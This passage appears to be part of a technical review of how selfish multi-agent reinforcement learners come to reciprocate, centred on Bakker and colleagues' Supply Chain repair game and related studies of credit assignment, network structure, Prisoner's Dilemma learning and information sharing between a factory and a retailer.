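However, this success seems to depend on giving the agents information they would normally have to find out. In a separate comparison of three-run averages, Le Gléau and colleagues told some agents who could help whom and who was doing so. These agents scored 14.5 for incentive-compatibility and 0.3 for safety in the circle. When agents had to detect both from behaviour, the scores fell to −16.0 and −14.1. Efficiency stayed high at 57.9 because these agents kept helping, but they helped defectors nearly as much as agents that always help do. Le Gléau and colleagues acknowledge that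 their agents struggle to detect cooperation. They don't say which setting the main comparison used, but its scores are close to those of the informed agents.

The detection formula may be part of the problem. Q_j is the value of taking one action and then behaving as a helper from the next step on, so a single unhelpful step lowers it very little. If an agent in the circular game takes one step away from its neighbour's coin, a helper could still turn round and fetch the coin two steps late. With a discount factor of 0.99, that delay would lower the value by only 2%, and the agent would score about 0.98 of full help. A defector that wandered about without picking up any coins could therefore pass for a helper most of the time. Recording who picked up whose coins, as the care matrix does for repairs, would avoid this, though it would miss help that was still on its way.

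The companion paper reports a further difficulty that arose even when agents knew exactly what the others did. In one version of its game, each player could help both the next player and the one after that. With six players, the graph-based rule produced good cooperation, while ordinary tit-for-tat failed completely. But with three or five players, there are two equally good circles, one using the short links and one using the long ones, and the players had trouble settling on the same one. Le Gléau and colleagues got better results overall by making each agent prefer the longest circle available, which brings in the most players, but this doesn't break a tie between two circles of the same length.

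The reciprocity in Collect is partly designed. The agents learned through training how to collect coins for one another, but the designers gave them policies that count other agents' rewards and wrote the rule for when to use those policies. In Supply Chain, nobody told the agents to help or to make their help conditional. The selfish agents in Collect did poorly, but their network took in only the contents of their own room, so they apparently had no way to learn that helping one agent affected what another did for them. Their result therefore doesn't show whether self-interested learners could discover a circle of help for themselves.

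### Two meanings of upstream and downstream

Biologists also study help that returns through a third party, which they call indirect reciprocity. *Individuals reciprocate negative actions revealing negative upstream reciprocity* (2023) describes upstream reciprocity as "paying it forward", where a person who has received help goes on to help somebody else. *Network Homophily and the Evolution of the Pay-It-Forward Reciprocity* gives the everyday example of holding a door open for whoever comes next. Downstream reciprocity works through reputation, with people helping those who are known to help others. "Upstream" and "downstream" here do not refer to position in a supply chain.

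| | In a supply chain | In biology |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream | Towards the source | Helping because one has received help |
| Downstream | Towards the sink | Helping those with a good reputation |

The same act can have opposite labels in the two vocabularies. If agent 2 repairs centre 3 because agent 1 has repaired centre 2, agent 2's care goes downstream, but a biologist would call this upstream reciprocity. The terms "paying forward" and "reputation-based help" avoid the confusion.

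The graph-based rule has elements of both paying forward and reputation. An agent gives more when it has received more from anyone, and it gives less to agents that have not helped others.

### Why paying forward loses to defectors

Dubey and Chakraborty (2026), in *Upstream reciprocity versus downstream reciprocity*, show why paying forward doesn't survive by itself. In their basic model, individuals from a very large population meet at random. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by c and raises the other's by b, with b > c. At any time, a fraction h of those who pay forward are grateful for earlier help and will help whomever they meet. Defectors never help.

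If x is the share of the population that pays forward and 1 − x the share that defects, then each type's average payoff is:

- Paying forward: x × h(b − c) + (1 − x) × (−hc) = xhb − hc
- Defecting: xhb

Both types receive the same help, xhb, because grateful individuals help others regardless of who they are. Only those who pay forward bear the cost of helping, so they always earn hc less than the others, however common they are. Natural selection therefore removes them, apart from the few that random mutation puts back.

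The calculation treats h as fixed. In a population full of defectors, few agents would receive help, so h would fall towards 0. The disadvantage would shrink too, but only because the agents that pass help on had stopped helping.

In Supply Chain, an agent that follows the own-centre rule pays help forward in a sense, because the rule doesn't depend on who mended its centre. But agent 4 gains more than it loses by repairing centre 3, so the net cost c is negative and the disadvantage becomes an advantage. The biologists' result is a better guide to repairs towards the sink, where the net cost is positive.

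### Adding helpers who look at reputation

Reputation-based helpers change the result because they refuse to help defectors. Suppose they make up a share y of the population, and a fraction g of those who pay forward have a good reputation. Dubey and Chakraborty's payoffs then give those who pay forward an advantage over defectors of

ygb − hc

This is positive when y exceeds hc/(gb). With b = 1, c = 0.1, h = 0.7 and g = 0.8, reputation-based helpers need to make up only about 9% of the population. But those who pay forward must also compete with the reputation-based helpers. The values of h and of the two groups' reputations determine whether all three types coexist, the reputation-based helpers take over, or the outcome depends on the starting mix.

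Dubey and Chakraborty also simulated finite populations in which each individual met only its neighbours on a network. They compared three ways of renewing the population:

- Every generation replaces everyone, and all individuals start out grateful and with a good reputation.
- About a tenth of the population updates at a time, but everybody's gratitude and reputation are reset each generation.
- About a tenth updates at a time, and only the newcomers start afresh.

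Reputation-based helpers raised the overall level of cooperation in all three cases. They also made paying forward more common in the first two, but rarer in the third because old grievances lasted. Someone who pays forward and then meets a defector loses gratitude, refuses to help the next individual and gets a bad reputation. Reputation-based helpers can't tell this person from a defector, so they withhold help, and the person has no occasion to become grateful again.

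The third case, which had no reputation-based helpers, also shows that counting types can mislead about how much individuals help. It had the largest share of individuals who pay help forward, but in large, well-connected populations almost nobody helped, because most of those individuals had met a defector and had behaved like one since.

Paying forward did best when each individual had only a few neighbours, between two and about five depending on the case. In sparse networks, those who pay forward can form clusters and keep one another grateful, with few links to defectors outside. With more neighbours, defectors reach further into the clusters. This affects reputation-based helpers less because they can refuse to help any defector they meet.

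## How selfish agents learn to care

The Supply Chain agents began with random neural networks, whereas the agents in Collect began with ready-made policies for helping one another. Repairs appeared among the Supply Chain agents in stages, and most stages depended on an earlier one.

### One training run in four phases

Bakker and colleagues divided one typical run into four phases at the points where rewards changed abruptly. The first three ended within about 120 million of the billion training steps. The agents change places between episodes, so "agent 2" here means whichever agent owns centre 2.

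In the first phase, which lasted about 20 million steps or 20,000 episodes, the agents learned to find their own centres and process units. They also tried some upstream repairs.

By about 40 million steps, agent 2 was repairing centre 1 consistently, and agents 3 and 4 were doing so less often. Agent 2 may have done the most because it gained the most from the repairs. Under the game's rules, if centre 1 is always repaired after a breakage and nobody repairs the other centres, agent 2's average income rises from 2.3 to 4.0 points per episode, agent 3's from 1.7 to 2.3, and agent 4's from 1.5 to 1.7.

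During the third phase, agent 2 learned that repairing centre 1 increased its reward only when its own centre, centre 2, was working. Agent 1 then learned to repair centre 2, so agent 2 kept repairing centre 1. Care reciprocity (S) and agent 2's reward both rose sharply. Meanwhile, agent 4 began to repair centre 3 to improve its own supply.

In the last phase, agent 3 learned that agent 4 helped only when centre 4 was working, and began to repair the centre. A noticeable number of units reached the sink only after that.

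Agent 2's selectiveness mattered as much as its help. If it had kept repairing centre 1 whatever the state of its own centre, agent 1 could have left centre 2 broken without being worse off.

### A second run in a different order

Bakker and colleagues also published a second typical run, in which mutual care came last.

| Phase | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Until 20 million steps: agents process units and try upstream repairs | Until 80 million: agent 4 learns to repair centre 1 |
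| 2 | Until 40 million: agent 2 repairs centre 1, as do agents 3 and 4 to a lesser extent | Until 130 million: agents 2 and 3 also repair centre 1 |
| 3 | Until 120 million: agents 1 and 2 repair each other's centres, and agent 4 repairs centre 3 | Until 200 million: agent 3 repairs centre 2, and agent 4 repairs centre 3 to a lesser extent |
| 4 | Until convergence: agents 3 and 4 repair each other's centres | Until 350 million: agents 3 and 4 repair each other's centres |

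Agent 4 has the least to gain from a repair to centre 1, but in the second run it was the first to learn to make one. Luck probably played a large part, since an agent can't learn the value of a repair until it has made one by chance. The layout may have helped too. The track runs in a circle, so centre 4 may be as close to centre 1 as centre 2 is.

At the end of the third phase of the second run, all the help that Bakker and colleagues describe went upstream. They mention no help from agent 1, even in the last phase. If agent 1 gave none, it didn't need to, because the agents downstream had their own reasons to keep centre 1 working.

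They call the two runs archetypal of all eight. Averaging the eight runs hides the phases because the jumps came at different times. An average curve would make it look as if agents learn to care gradually, which is false.

### Why agents miss a good trade

Suppose agent 1 happens to repair centre 2 early in training. If agent 2 hasn't yet learned to repair centre 1, agent 1 gets no reward for its trip, and the learning algorithm doesn't make such trips more likely. The same trip would earn a reward once agent 2 has learned to repair centre 1, so agent 1 has to try it again then and connect the reward with a repair it made many steps earlier. Researchers call the problem of making this connection credit assignment.

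Malenfant and Richards (2025), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, studied credit assignment in a game where two agents each have a locked door but share one key. An agent earns a small reward for opening its own door, and both earn a larger one, equal to the two small rewards combined, if both doors open within 150 steps. The first agent to use the key must therefore drop it for the other. The key is of no further use to that agent, so selfishness can't be the obstacle. But each agent sees only the nine squares around it, and an agent that finds the key can't tell whether the other has already used it and left it there. Malenfant and Richards call dropping the key a "hidden gift".

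They tested nine learning algorithms, with ten runs of 10,000 episodes in each of 32 parallel copies of the game. With all nine, both doors ended up open less often than if the agents had acted at random. Several algorithms also made agents drop the key less often than chance. Telling agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key didn't help. When agents could also observe their own last action, the more elaborate algorithms still failed, but the simplest policy-gradient agents did much better than random, with widely varying success.

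Surprisingly, this small addition made the difference even though the agents already had a form of memory. An agent that can't detect that it dropped the key is unlikely to link the drop to a much later reward. Malenfant and Richards also derived a correction to the learning rule that accounts for changes in the other agent's policy. A simplified version, which uses only the agent's own policy, gave the steadiest results. It requires the agent to distinguish the individual part of its reward from the shared part.

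The original runs may also have been too short. They lasted at most 48 million steps, and in the second Supply Chain run no agent learned to help consistently until about 80 million steps. The games differ too much for a close comparison, but failure after 48 million steps doesn't show that agents would never learn.

*Emergent Reciprocity Through Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Nguyen, Malenfant and Richards, 2025) describes a related experiment with a similar outcome. Four agents gathered berries on a 30-by-30 grid, with a different kind of berry in each quarter. Each agent's reward came only at the end of an episode and grew exponentially with the number of kinds it had collected. Agents could have left surplus berries at a central meeting point for others to take. They dropped berries early in training, but the rate fell to nearly zero over 7,000 episodes,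 and they mostly gathered what grew in their own quarter. The learning algorithm may be partly responsible, because it belongs to a family that also failed in the key game.

Supply Chain has an advantage over both of these games because agent 2 profits from repairing centre 1 even if no other agent ever helps it. Agent 2 can therefore learn this on its own, which gives agent 1 something to gain by helping in return. In the key game, the gift brings nothing until the other agent has learned to use the key.

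### Fixed and random positions

An upstream incentive isn't enough by itself. Bakker and colleagues found that agents learned to care only when their positions changed at random from one episode to the next, not when each agent was assigned to the same centre throughout training.

The evidence is a comparison of group rewards, averaged over eight runs, with no care matrix for the fixed agents. Group reward is a good enough measure here because it closely tracks the number of repairs when self-repair is off.

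Bakker and colleagues describe the failure as overfitting, meaning that the agents adapted too narrowly to one situation. An agent that always owns the same centre learns that it can earn a little by standing on its processing tile. This is a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. If the agent leaves the tile, it loses units immediately, and it gains little from repairing another agent's centre unless another agent is likely to repair its own. *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion about teams with a common task, suggesting that agents settle for specialised roles when exploring is difficult.

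Without repairs the line soon stops, and for most of the episode an agent would lose nothing by walking around, so the reward lost by leaving the tile can't fully explain the lack of repairs. More likely, walking around also gains the agent nothing, so training gradually removes the aimless movement that might have led to a first repair.

Nor does the explanation say why random positions help. Agent 2 has the same reason to repair centre 1 in both cases, and an agent that always owns centre 2 gets four times as much practice in that role. There are at least three ways in which changing places could make up for this:

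- An agent that has to find a different centre in each episode walks around more, and is more likely to step on a repair tile by accident.
- An agent that has learned at centre 2 to visit a broken neighbour may do the same when it owns centre 1, where its own reward would have taught it much more slowly.
- Agents meet a greater variety of partners. With eight agents divided evenly among four fixed positions, each centre would have only two possible owners instead of eight.

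If the second possibility is right, the first downstream repairs were a by-product of learning to repair upstream. Bakker and colleagues' description of the first run loosely fits this explanation, since upstream help came first, but they did not test it.

Newer evidence supports the third. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained selfish agents in a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy drawn at random. In an experiment with ten random starts, the agents learned to cooperate with each other. They ended up defecting if they trained only against another learner, or if the experimenters told them at the start which strategy or kind of opponent they faced.

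Weis and colleagues found that training against varied opponents taught an agent to identify its opponent from the first few rounds and adapt. A new agent trained against this adaptable one learned to extort it, taking more than an equal share while making cooperation the adaptable agent's best response. When two extortionists trained together, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both ended up cooperating.

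Nobody has looked for extortion in Supply Chain. If agents learn to care because their partners vary, agents with fixed positions should learn to care when they train with a large enough pool of partners. If they learn to care because they change roles, four agents that always play together should learn to care as long as they swap centres. Either experiment would only require changing how the program assigns agents to centres.

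### The veil of ignorance

Bakker and colleagues compare random positions to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance". In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls imagines people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. Someone who might turn out to be poor has a reason to choose rules that treat the poor well. Similarly, a Supply Chain agent has to learn one policy that it will use at every centre.

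The comparison fails once the episode starts, because the agent then knows which centre it owns and can behave differently at centre 1 than at centre 4. It also has no selfish reason to treat the owner of centre 4 well just because it may own that centre next time. How it is treated there will depend on other agents' policies, which it doesn't take into account.

The early fork shows that random positions guarantee little fairness. The other agents left centre 2 broken, so its owner earned far less than they did. If Bakker and colleagues kept their usual random assignment, every agent owned the neglected centre in about a quarter of its episodes, yet they all learned to neglect it. People behind Rawls's veil would hardly have agreed to that. Random positions seem to have helped the agents discover repairs, but that is an effect on learning rather than on fairness.

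### Does the network produce reciprocity?

Bakker and colleagues were surprised that selfish agents came to reciprocate at all. They credit the network, which they say organises the agents' interactions in a way that promotes reciprocity, "exactly in line with previous work in abstract network games". For this they cite Ohtsuki and Nowak's *Direct Reciprocity on Graphs* (2007).

In that model, each individual plays a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with every neighbour on a graph. Reciprocators use a strategy such as tit-for-tat, and defectors never cooperate. Strategies spread because successful individuals leave more offspring or attract imitators, not because individuals learn from their own experience. The effect of the network depends on the updating rule. Under "birth-death" updating, an individual reproduces with probability proportional to its success, and its offspring replaces a random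 neighbour. Under "death-birth" updating, a random individual dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the gap.

The table shows how large the benefit of a cooperative act must be, as a multiple of its cost, when each individual has three neighbours and there is a 50% chance of another round.

| Condition | No network | Birth-death | Death-birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few defectors cannot spread | 2.00 | 2.50 | 1.55 |
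| Selection favours a lone reciprocator | 4.00 | 3.25 | 1.72 |
| Reciprocators do better whatever their share | Impossible | 4.00 | 1.86 |

The network helps reciprocators in every way under death-birth updating. Under birth-death updating, it helps them gain a foothold but makes it harder for them to keep defectors out. So the model doesn't support a general claim that networks promote reciprocity.

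Ohtsuki and Nowak's model is also a poor match for Supply Chain. It assumes a large population in which everyone has at least three neighbours and payoffs have only a weak effect on who reproduces. The chain has four positions, nobody reproduces or copies anyone, and an agent may repair any centre, not just a neighbour's. The model also has no equivalent of agent 2's one-sided dependence on centre 1.

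*The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) provides a better comparison, because its agents learn only from their own rewards. The researchers placed 32 deep Q-learners, which estimate the value of each action with a neural network, on 300 random graphs of three types. In each round, every agent played a Prisoner's Dilemma against a random neighbour and could see only that neighbour's previous move. After 100,000 rounds, the researchers measured how often both players defected.

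Mutual defection was more common in dense graphs and in graphs with short paths between agents. In graphs that link each pair of agents with a fixed probability, most runs ended in complete mutual defection once that probability exceeded 0.2. In "small-world" graphs, which start as a regular ring and have some of their links moved at random, mutual defection stayed below 60% when the average path between two agents was longer than 3.5 links, but rose above 90% in some graphs with average paths shorter than 3.

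Son and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that an agent with many neighbours seldom meets the same strategy twice in a row, so a cooperative move is less likely to bring a cooperative reply, much as if the agent gave less weight to future rewards. The second is that short paths let defection spread quickly from one agent to the next. In two of the graph types, denser graphs also had shorter paths, so the effects of neighbour count and path length are hard to separate. The small-world graphs all had the same number of links, so they are better evidence for the effect of path length. But moving links also breaks up groups of mutual neighbours, which may affect cooperation too.

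Supply Chain agents deal with the same three partners for 1000 steps, so they should benefit from repeated contact as this account predicts. The path-length thresholds for 32 agents don't apply to four. Both experiments are compatible with the idea that a few regular partners help selfish learners cooperate, but neither the number of partners nor path length explains why help in the chain started upstream.

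### When agents can recognise each other

Knowing a partner's identity did not help agents cooperate in a separate experiment by Son and colleagues, in which agents chose their partners and any agent could play any other. Each setting had 20 runs. When agents saw only a partner's last move, adding the partner's identity cut mutual cooperation to less than 30% of games. When they saw the last five or ten moves, mutual cooperation was above 50%, and identity made no significant difference.

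The proposed explanation is that defectors have an easier task when agents recognize each other by identity. A defector only has to learn to exploit the agent it picks, but cooperators are popular partners and have to learn to retaliate against many defectors one by one, which takes longer. With a longer record of moves, agents can respond to a partner's behavior instead, and apply what they learn from one defector to the rest.

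This agrees with Weis and colleagues' finding that labels led to defection. It may also apply to fixed positions, where an agent's place in the line partly reveals its identity. If the same agent is always at centre 4, agent 3 can learn to deal with that one neighbour without learning to respond to behaviour in general. Bakker and colleagues don't say whether the agents differ in colour, so it isn't clear how well the agents could recognise each other when they changed places.

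### Selfish learners that fail, and some that don't

It was reasonable to be surprised by reciprocity in Supply Chain, given earlier results with selfish agents. In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) trained pairs of selfish agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Two cooperators got 2 points each and two defectors got nothing. If only one agent defected, it got 4 points and the cooperator lost 2. Each game had a 10% chance of ending after every round. Across ten runs, the agents converged on defection.

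Baker addressed this by randomising how much of their rewards the agents shared during training. In one episode an agent might receive a large part of its partner's reward, and in another almost none. Each agent saw only a noisy estimate of how much was shared, with its own noise level, so it often had to judge from its partner's behaviour whether their interests were aligned. Baker then tested the agents in the original game with no sharing and no noise. They cooperated with each other and defected more often against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated.

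Uncertainty was important, because reciprocity never appeared when agents always shared rewards equally with teammates and knew exactly who their teammates were. The same method produced alliances in a survival game with enough food for only two of three agents. In some versions, one agent accounted for up to 90% of the deaths in an episode because the other two had learned to keep it away from the food. Like the pairs in Supply Chain, these two cooperated without benefiting the agent they left out.

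Selfish agents can learn to cooperate even in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) shows that simple Q-learners can move from constant defection to a cooperative strategy called Pavlov, or win-stay, lose-shift. A Pavlov player cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. The learners can make this shift when they start with suitably high estimates of future reward, which encourage them to try cooperating.

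In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), Q-learners with no memory of earlier moves cooperated when the joint gain was large, but they repeatedly lapsed into defection and then returned to cooperation. The defections couldn't have been retaliation, because the learners had no record of what their partner had done. High cooperation among selfish learners therefore doesn't prove reciprocity.

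### How much the future has to count

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) works out when cooperation is stable among agents that learn from their own rewards. A strategy is stable if each action it prescribes earns more discounted reward than any alternative, given that everyone else follows the strategy too. Learners that are already close to a stable strategy will settle on it.

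Take a game in which a cooperative act costs the giver 1 point and brings the other player 5. Two Pavlov players earn 4 points each per round. If one of them defects, it gets 5 points in that round and nothing in the next, when both defect, and then both cooperate again. Cooperation is the better choice if 4 + 4γ exceeds 5, so the discount factor γ must be above 0.25. For a benefit b and a cost c, the general condition is

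γ > c / (b − c)

A harsher strategy, Grim, never cooperates again after a partner defects. It requires only γ > c/b, but one exploratory defection can end cooperation permanently. Tit-for-tat fails the test altogether. A learner that values the future enough does best against a tit-for-tat player by always cooperating, even right after a defection, so it stops playing tit-for-tat itself. This is another reason to doubt that the Supply Chain agents settled on strict tit-for-tat.

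The condition may also partly explain why Baker's selfish agents failed. In their game b was 4 and c was 2, so Pavlov, the most robust form of cooperation, would have required γ to exceed 1, which is impossible. This explanation is likely but not certain, because Baker's agents had longer memories than the theory assumes. Geng and colleagues simulated the game with b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.999, and agents that started as defectors learned to play Pavlov.

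Their model of a changing environment comes closer to Supply Chain. Two agents share a world that is either productive or degraded. Any defection degrades it, and it recovers when both cooperate. If a cooperative act brings the other player b_A points in the productive state and b_B in the degraded one, then cooperating in both states is stable when

γ > c / (b_A − b_B)

With benefits of 5 and 2 and a cost of 1, γ must exceed one third. The agents don't need to remember what their partner did, because the state of the world is reason enough to cooperate. A broken centre 1 has a similar effect on the agents downstream, so the model fits upstream repairs better than downstream ones.

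Cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups, because each member has less influence on what happens next. In a version where players contribute to a common pot, contributions are multiplied by 2.8 in the productive state and by 1.2 in the degraded one. With these multipliers, the theory allows stable cooperation in groups of up to four.

By this standard, Supply Chain agents value the future more than enough. When the line is flowing, each centre breaks about every 40 steps. Suppose agent 1 spends ten steps repairing centre 2, losing about 0.35 points, and agent 2 repairs centre 1 forty steps later, which is worth about 4 points to agent 1. At γ = 0.99, those 4 points are worth 2.7 when agent 1 decides whether to help. Even if agent 1 were away for twenty steps and lost about 1.1 points, helping would be worthwhile. Impatience therefore doesn't explain why agents 1 and 2 took up to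 120 million steps to start helping each other.

Geng and colleagues' account of how learners escape from defection may be more relevant. An agent that updates its estimates from a small batch of experience makes larger random errors, and a lucky error can move it from one stable pattern to another. In their simulations, smaller batches led to faster escapes. Agents on sparser networks also reached cooperation sooner, which Geng and colleagues attribute to agents playing fewer games between updates. Son and colleagues explain a similar result differently.

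The changes in the two Supply Chain runs were sudden and came at unpredictable times, as one would expect if agents had to wait for a lucky accident. Training new groups with different batch sizes would show whether noise in the updates matters. If it does, the first mutual repairs should happen earlier with smaller batches. If the delay comes mainly from the difficulty of getting two agents onto the right tiles, starting some episodes with a helper already on the repair tile should make more difference than changing the batch size.

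## Retraining agents in a changed environment

A designer who wants agents to help one another can change the conditions in which they learn. Bakker and colleagues tried this in Supply Chain by letting centres repair themselves and by moving them further apart. For each setting, they trained new groups from random starts, with eight runs per setting, and compared the groups once training had settled. The agents in the self-repair setting had never trained without it. Comparing the settings therefore shows which habits agents learn in each, but not how a group trained without self-repair would act if its centres began to repair themselves. Testing that requires frozen agents, whose policies stay fixed while something around them changes.

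### Centres that mend themselves

When self-repair is on, a broken centre's chance of mending at each step is 1 divided by the "repair time". A repair time of 10 means a 10% chance per step and an average breakdown of ten steps. Two agents can still mend the centre sooner themselves.

Care reciprocity (S) fell significantly and the remaining help went mostly upstream, while group reward did not improve significantly. Bakker and colleagues point out that a manager might expect such technology to raise everyone's income and leave cooperation as it was.

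The likely reason is that the agents needed each other less. If centre 1 breaks and the repair time is 10, an average of one unit arrives before the centre is repaired. The first arrival can wait safely and only later ones are lost, so each breakdown destroys about half a unit on average. A centre handles four units per breakdown, so agent 1 could process about 89% of the units sent to it without help, worth 89 points per episode. In the basic game, agent 1 earns 4 points without helpers.

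Self-repair ruins the trade between agents 1 and 2. In the basic game, agent 2's repair of centre 1 is worth about 4 points to agent 1. With a repair time of 10, it is worth half a point at most and often nothing, because a helper that needs five steps to arrive has a 41% chance of finding the centre already repaired. Agent 1 also no longer has to repair centre 2 to keep getting agent 2's help, since centre 2 recovers by itself.

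Agent 2 still has some reason to visit centre 1, because any unit that vanishes there never reaches agent 2. This would explain why upstream help survived better.

The fall in S and the shift upstream are partly the same finding, since S is 0 when all help goes upstream. Fewer repairs may also have lowered S. Raw counts of manual repairs at each repair time would show how much of the fall came from this.

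The lack of a clear gain in group reward is harder to explain. By the same rough estimate, with a repair time of 10, four agents that never left their posts would earn about 300 of the 400 possible points. Groups that repaired by hand may already have earned nearly that much, or the agents with self-repair may have earned less than the estimate. The eight runs also differed widely, so a real gain could have gone undetected. Slower self-repair would help much less. With a repair time of 100, agent 1 alone could process only about 31% of its units.

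### Centres further apart

When Bakker and colleagues widened the gaps in their straight chain from 2 tiles to 20, with self-repair off, group reward fell and S rose, but care direction (D) did not change significantly.

Most of the fall in reward must come from the repairs. A round trip to a neighbour takes about four steps at the shortest distance and forty at the longest. By the earlier estimate, a helper with a steady supply loses 0.06 of a unit on the short trip and 3.0 units on the long one, while the broken centre waits at least twenty steps for its nearest helper. Units also take longer to travel down the line, but this lowers the whole group's reward by only about 11 points per episode.

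Bakker and colleagues argue that S rises because longer trips make care more demanding and reciprocity therefore more important. The layout suggests one way this could happen. When neighbours are 2 tiles apart, agent 4 is 6 tiles from centre 1 and can get there about four steps after agent 2. When neighbours are 20 tiles apart, it arrives about forty steps later, so agent 1 has to rely on agent 2. If agents 3 and 4 then stop visiting centre 1, the one-way help disappears and mostly pairs of neighbours remain. Care matrices for the shortest and longest chains would test this.

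The rise in S is stronger evidence of a change in behaviour than its fall under self-repair. Without self-repair, group reward closely tracks the number of repairs, so the distant agents must have made fewer repairs. That would normally lower S, but it rose.

S probably cannot keep rising with distance. At 20 tiles, agent 1 gives up about 3.0 units to repair centre 2 and can expect a repair in return worth about 2.7 points after discounting. The trade roughly breaks even when both sides are discounted. At greater distances, agent 1 should stop helping and S should fall again.

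Schank and McElreath (2013) found a similar effect of cost in a different kind of model, described in *Increased Costs of Cooperation Help Cooperators in the Long Run*. They simulated a population spread over space whose members needed altruistic help from others to survive and reproduce, and higher costs eventually favoured the cooperators. The resemblance is only suggestive, because their individuals multiply or die out according to how well they do, whereas the supply-chain agents learn. But both results count against the assumption that raising the cost of help always makes it less mutual.

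### Is it a loss to need less help?

Bakker and colleagues conclude that a designer may have to choose between encouraging care and increasing group reward. In systems that include both people and agents, they would not want to maximise reward "at the expense of cooperation", and they cite the philosopher Virginia Held's work on the ethics of care. On this view, a designer might accept a somewhat less productive layout because its members help each other more evenly.

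One could object that needing less help is no loss. Nobody would move workbenches apart just to make colleagues walk further to help one another. Among people, helping can build trust or friendship that is valuable in itself, but a Supply Chain agent gains only the points that follow from a repair. The distance experiment is especially weak support for protecting cooperation, because agents in the longer chains exchanged help more evenly but gave less of it. A designer who chose the longer chain would get a higher S but less reward and less care.

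Self-repair is more concerning because it may not always work. A group that had never learned to repair by hand would earn fewer than ten points in an episode without self-repair. The habit of helping protects a group when self-repair fails, so its value depends on how often that happens.

Economists have studied the same problem in real insurance. *Public versus Private Risk Sharing* (2010) examines whether a tax system that evens out incomes leaves people better protected against bad luck. Public insurance generally helps when private insurance is limited because some markets don't exist. But when nobody can fully enforce private insurance, people keep paying in only to avoid being excluded. A public scheme makes exclusion less painful, and private insurance can then shrink so much that people end up less protected overall. With self-repair, agent 1 likewise loses little if agent 2 stays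 away.

Attanasio and Ríos-Rull, in *Consumption smoothing in island economies*, show that compulsory public insurance can either raise or lower wellbeing when private arrangements depend on voluntary compliance. They also document that Mexico's Progresa programme of payments to households displaced some private transfers. Pavan and Colussi fitted a model to that programme and estimated that it displaced between 3% and 10% of earlier private transfers. Sharing between recipients and non-recipients declined, yet every household gained overall.

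The Mexican evidence supports the objection. Less mutual help was compatible with everyone being better off, and measuring reciprocity alone would have made the programme look harmful. The corresponding test in Supply Chain is whether rewards hold up, including in episodes where self-repair fails, but Bakker and colleagues' results cover only episodes where it works.

### A factory that reports its stock

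Agents can also help each other by sharing information. *Sharing is caring* (Wang, Wang and Sobey, 2026) trained a factory and a retailer as separate learners and varied what the factory told the retailer about its stock. It grew out of *Collaborating in a competitive world* (Wang, Wang and Sobey, 2025), which found that the balance of power between the same pair depended on demand. The factory earned 1,497 points to the retailer's 394 when demand was high, but 93 to the retailer's 131 when it was low. Penalising each agent for the other's shortages changed their behaviour only slightly.

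The earlier study offers weak evidence for its suggestion that sharing information could be very valuable. It reported that, when demand was low, a single policy that ran both stations and saw everything earned 2,385 points, against 224 for separate learners. The published rules do not allow so large a total, because payments between the stations cancel out and customers who buy about two units per period at a price of 6 or less spend only about 360 points in 30 periods.

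The 2026 experiment works as follows:

- Each day the retailer orders up to 20 units from the factory, and the factory orders up to 20 from an outside supplier. An episode lasts 30 days, or less if there are more than six stockouts.
- Customers want about ten units a day when demand is high and about two when it is low.
- Storing a unit costs 0.2 points a day. Each unit of unmet demand costs the retailer 140 points and the factory 70.
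- The factory's report is absent, true, false or mixed. A false report is a random number between zero and the factory's capacity. In the mixed condition, the factory chooses among the other three options.
- In half the settings, each agent also pays a penalty for the other's stockouts: 10 points per missing unit for the retailer and 20 for the factory.

Wang and colleagues trained new agents for 60,000 simulated days in each condition and repeated every experiment ten times. They adjusted the reported rewards for the penalty to make the results comparable. The table gives the average reward of the factory, the retailer and the two together.

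| Setting | No report | True | False | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High demand, no penalty | 1696 / −373 / 1323 | 1693 / −376 / 1317 | 1711 / −376 / 1335 | 1672 / −361 / 1311 |
| High demand, penalty | 1653 / −391 / 1262 | 1636 / −440 / 1195 | 1719 / −407 / 1312 | 1651 / −363 / 1288 |
| Low demand, no penalty | 43 / −95 / −52 | 72 / −191 / −119 | −6 / −139 / −145 | 46 / −174 / −128 |
| Low demand, penalty | 5 / 3 / 8 | 110 / −88 / 22 | −10 / −135 / −145 | 34 / −89 / −55 |

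The retailer's losses come mostly from the published settings, which set the same selling price of 6 for both stations. The retailer therefore pays as much for a unit as its customers do, and it can gain only by selling the ten units it starts with.

When demand is high, the reports make little difference. The retailer has room for only 19 units and needs about ten a day, so it has to keep its shelves nearly full whatever the factory tells it. False reports gave the highest total, but without the penalty it was only 12 points higher than with silence, out of more than 1,300. The averages are given without ranges, so the difference may be due to chance.

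When demand is low, the retailer has more choice about when to order, and the results differ much more. Wang and colleagues conclude that reporting truthfully is the best policy in this case, raising the factory's reward by 158% and the retailer's by 7.5%. These percentages compare true reports with the penalty to no reports without it, so they combine the effects of the reports and the penalty. With the penalty in both cases, true reports raised the factory's reward from 5 to 110 but cut the retailer's from 3 to −88. Most of the improvement in the total reward came from the penalty, which raised it from −52 to 8 without reports, and adding true reports raised it to 22.

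Honesty therefore did not benefit both agents once the penalty was in place. When the retailer could see the factory's stock, it kept an average of 5 units instead of 6 and ran out nearly twice as often. It may have learned to rely on a factory that never ran short, leaving itself exposed to sudden demand from its own customers. In principle, the retailer could have ignored the factory's report and ordered as before, so its worse result suggests that training produced a poorer policy or that the factory changed its behaviour in a way that hurt the retailer.

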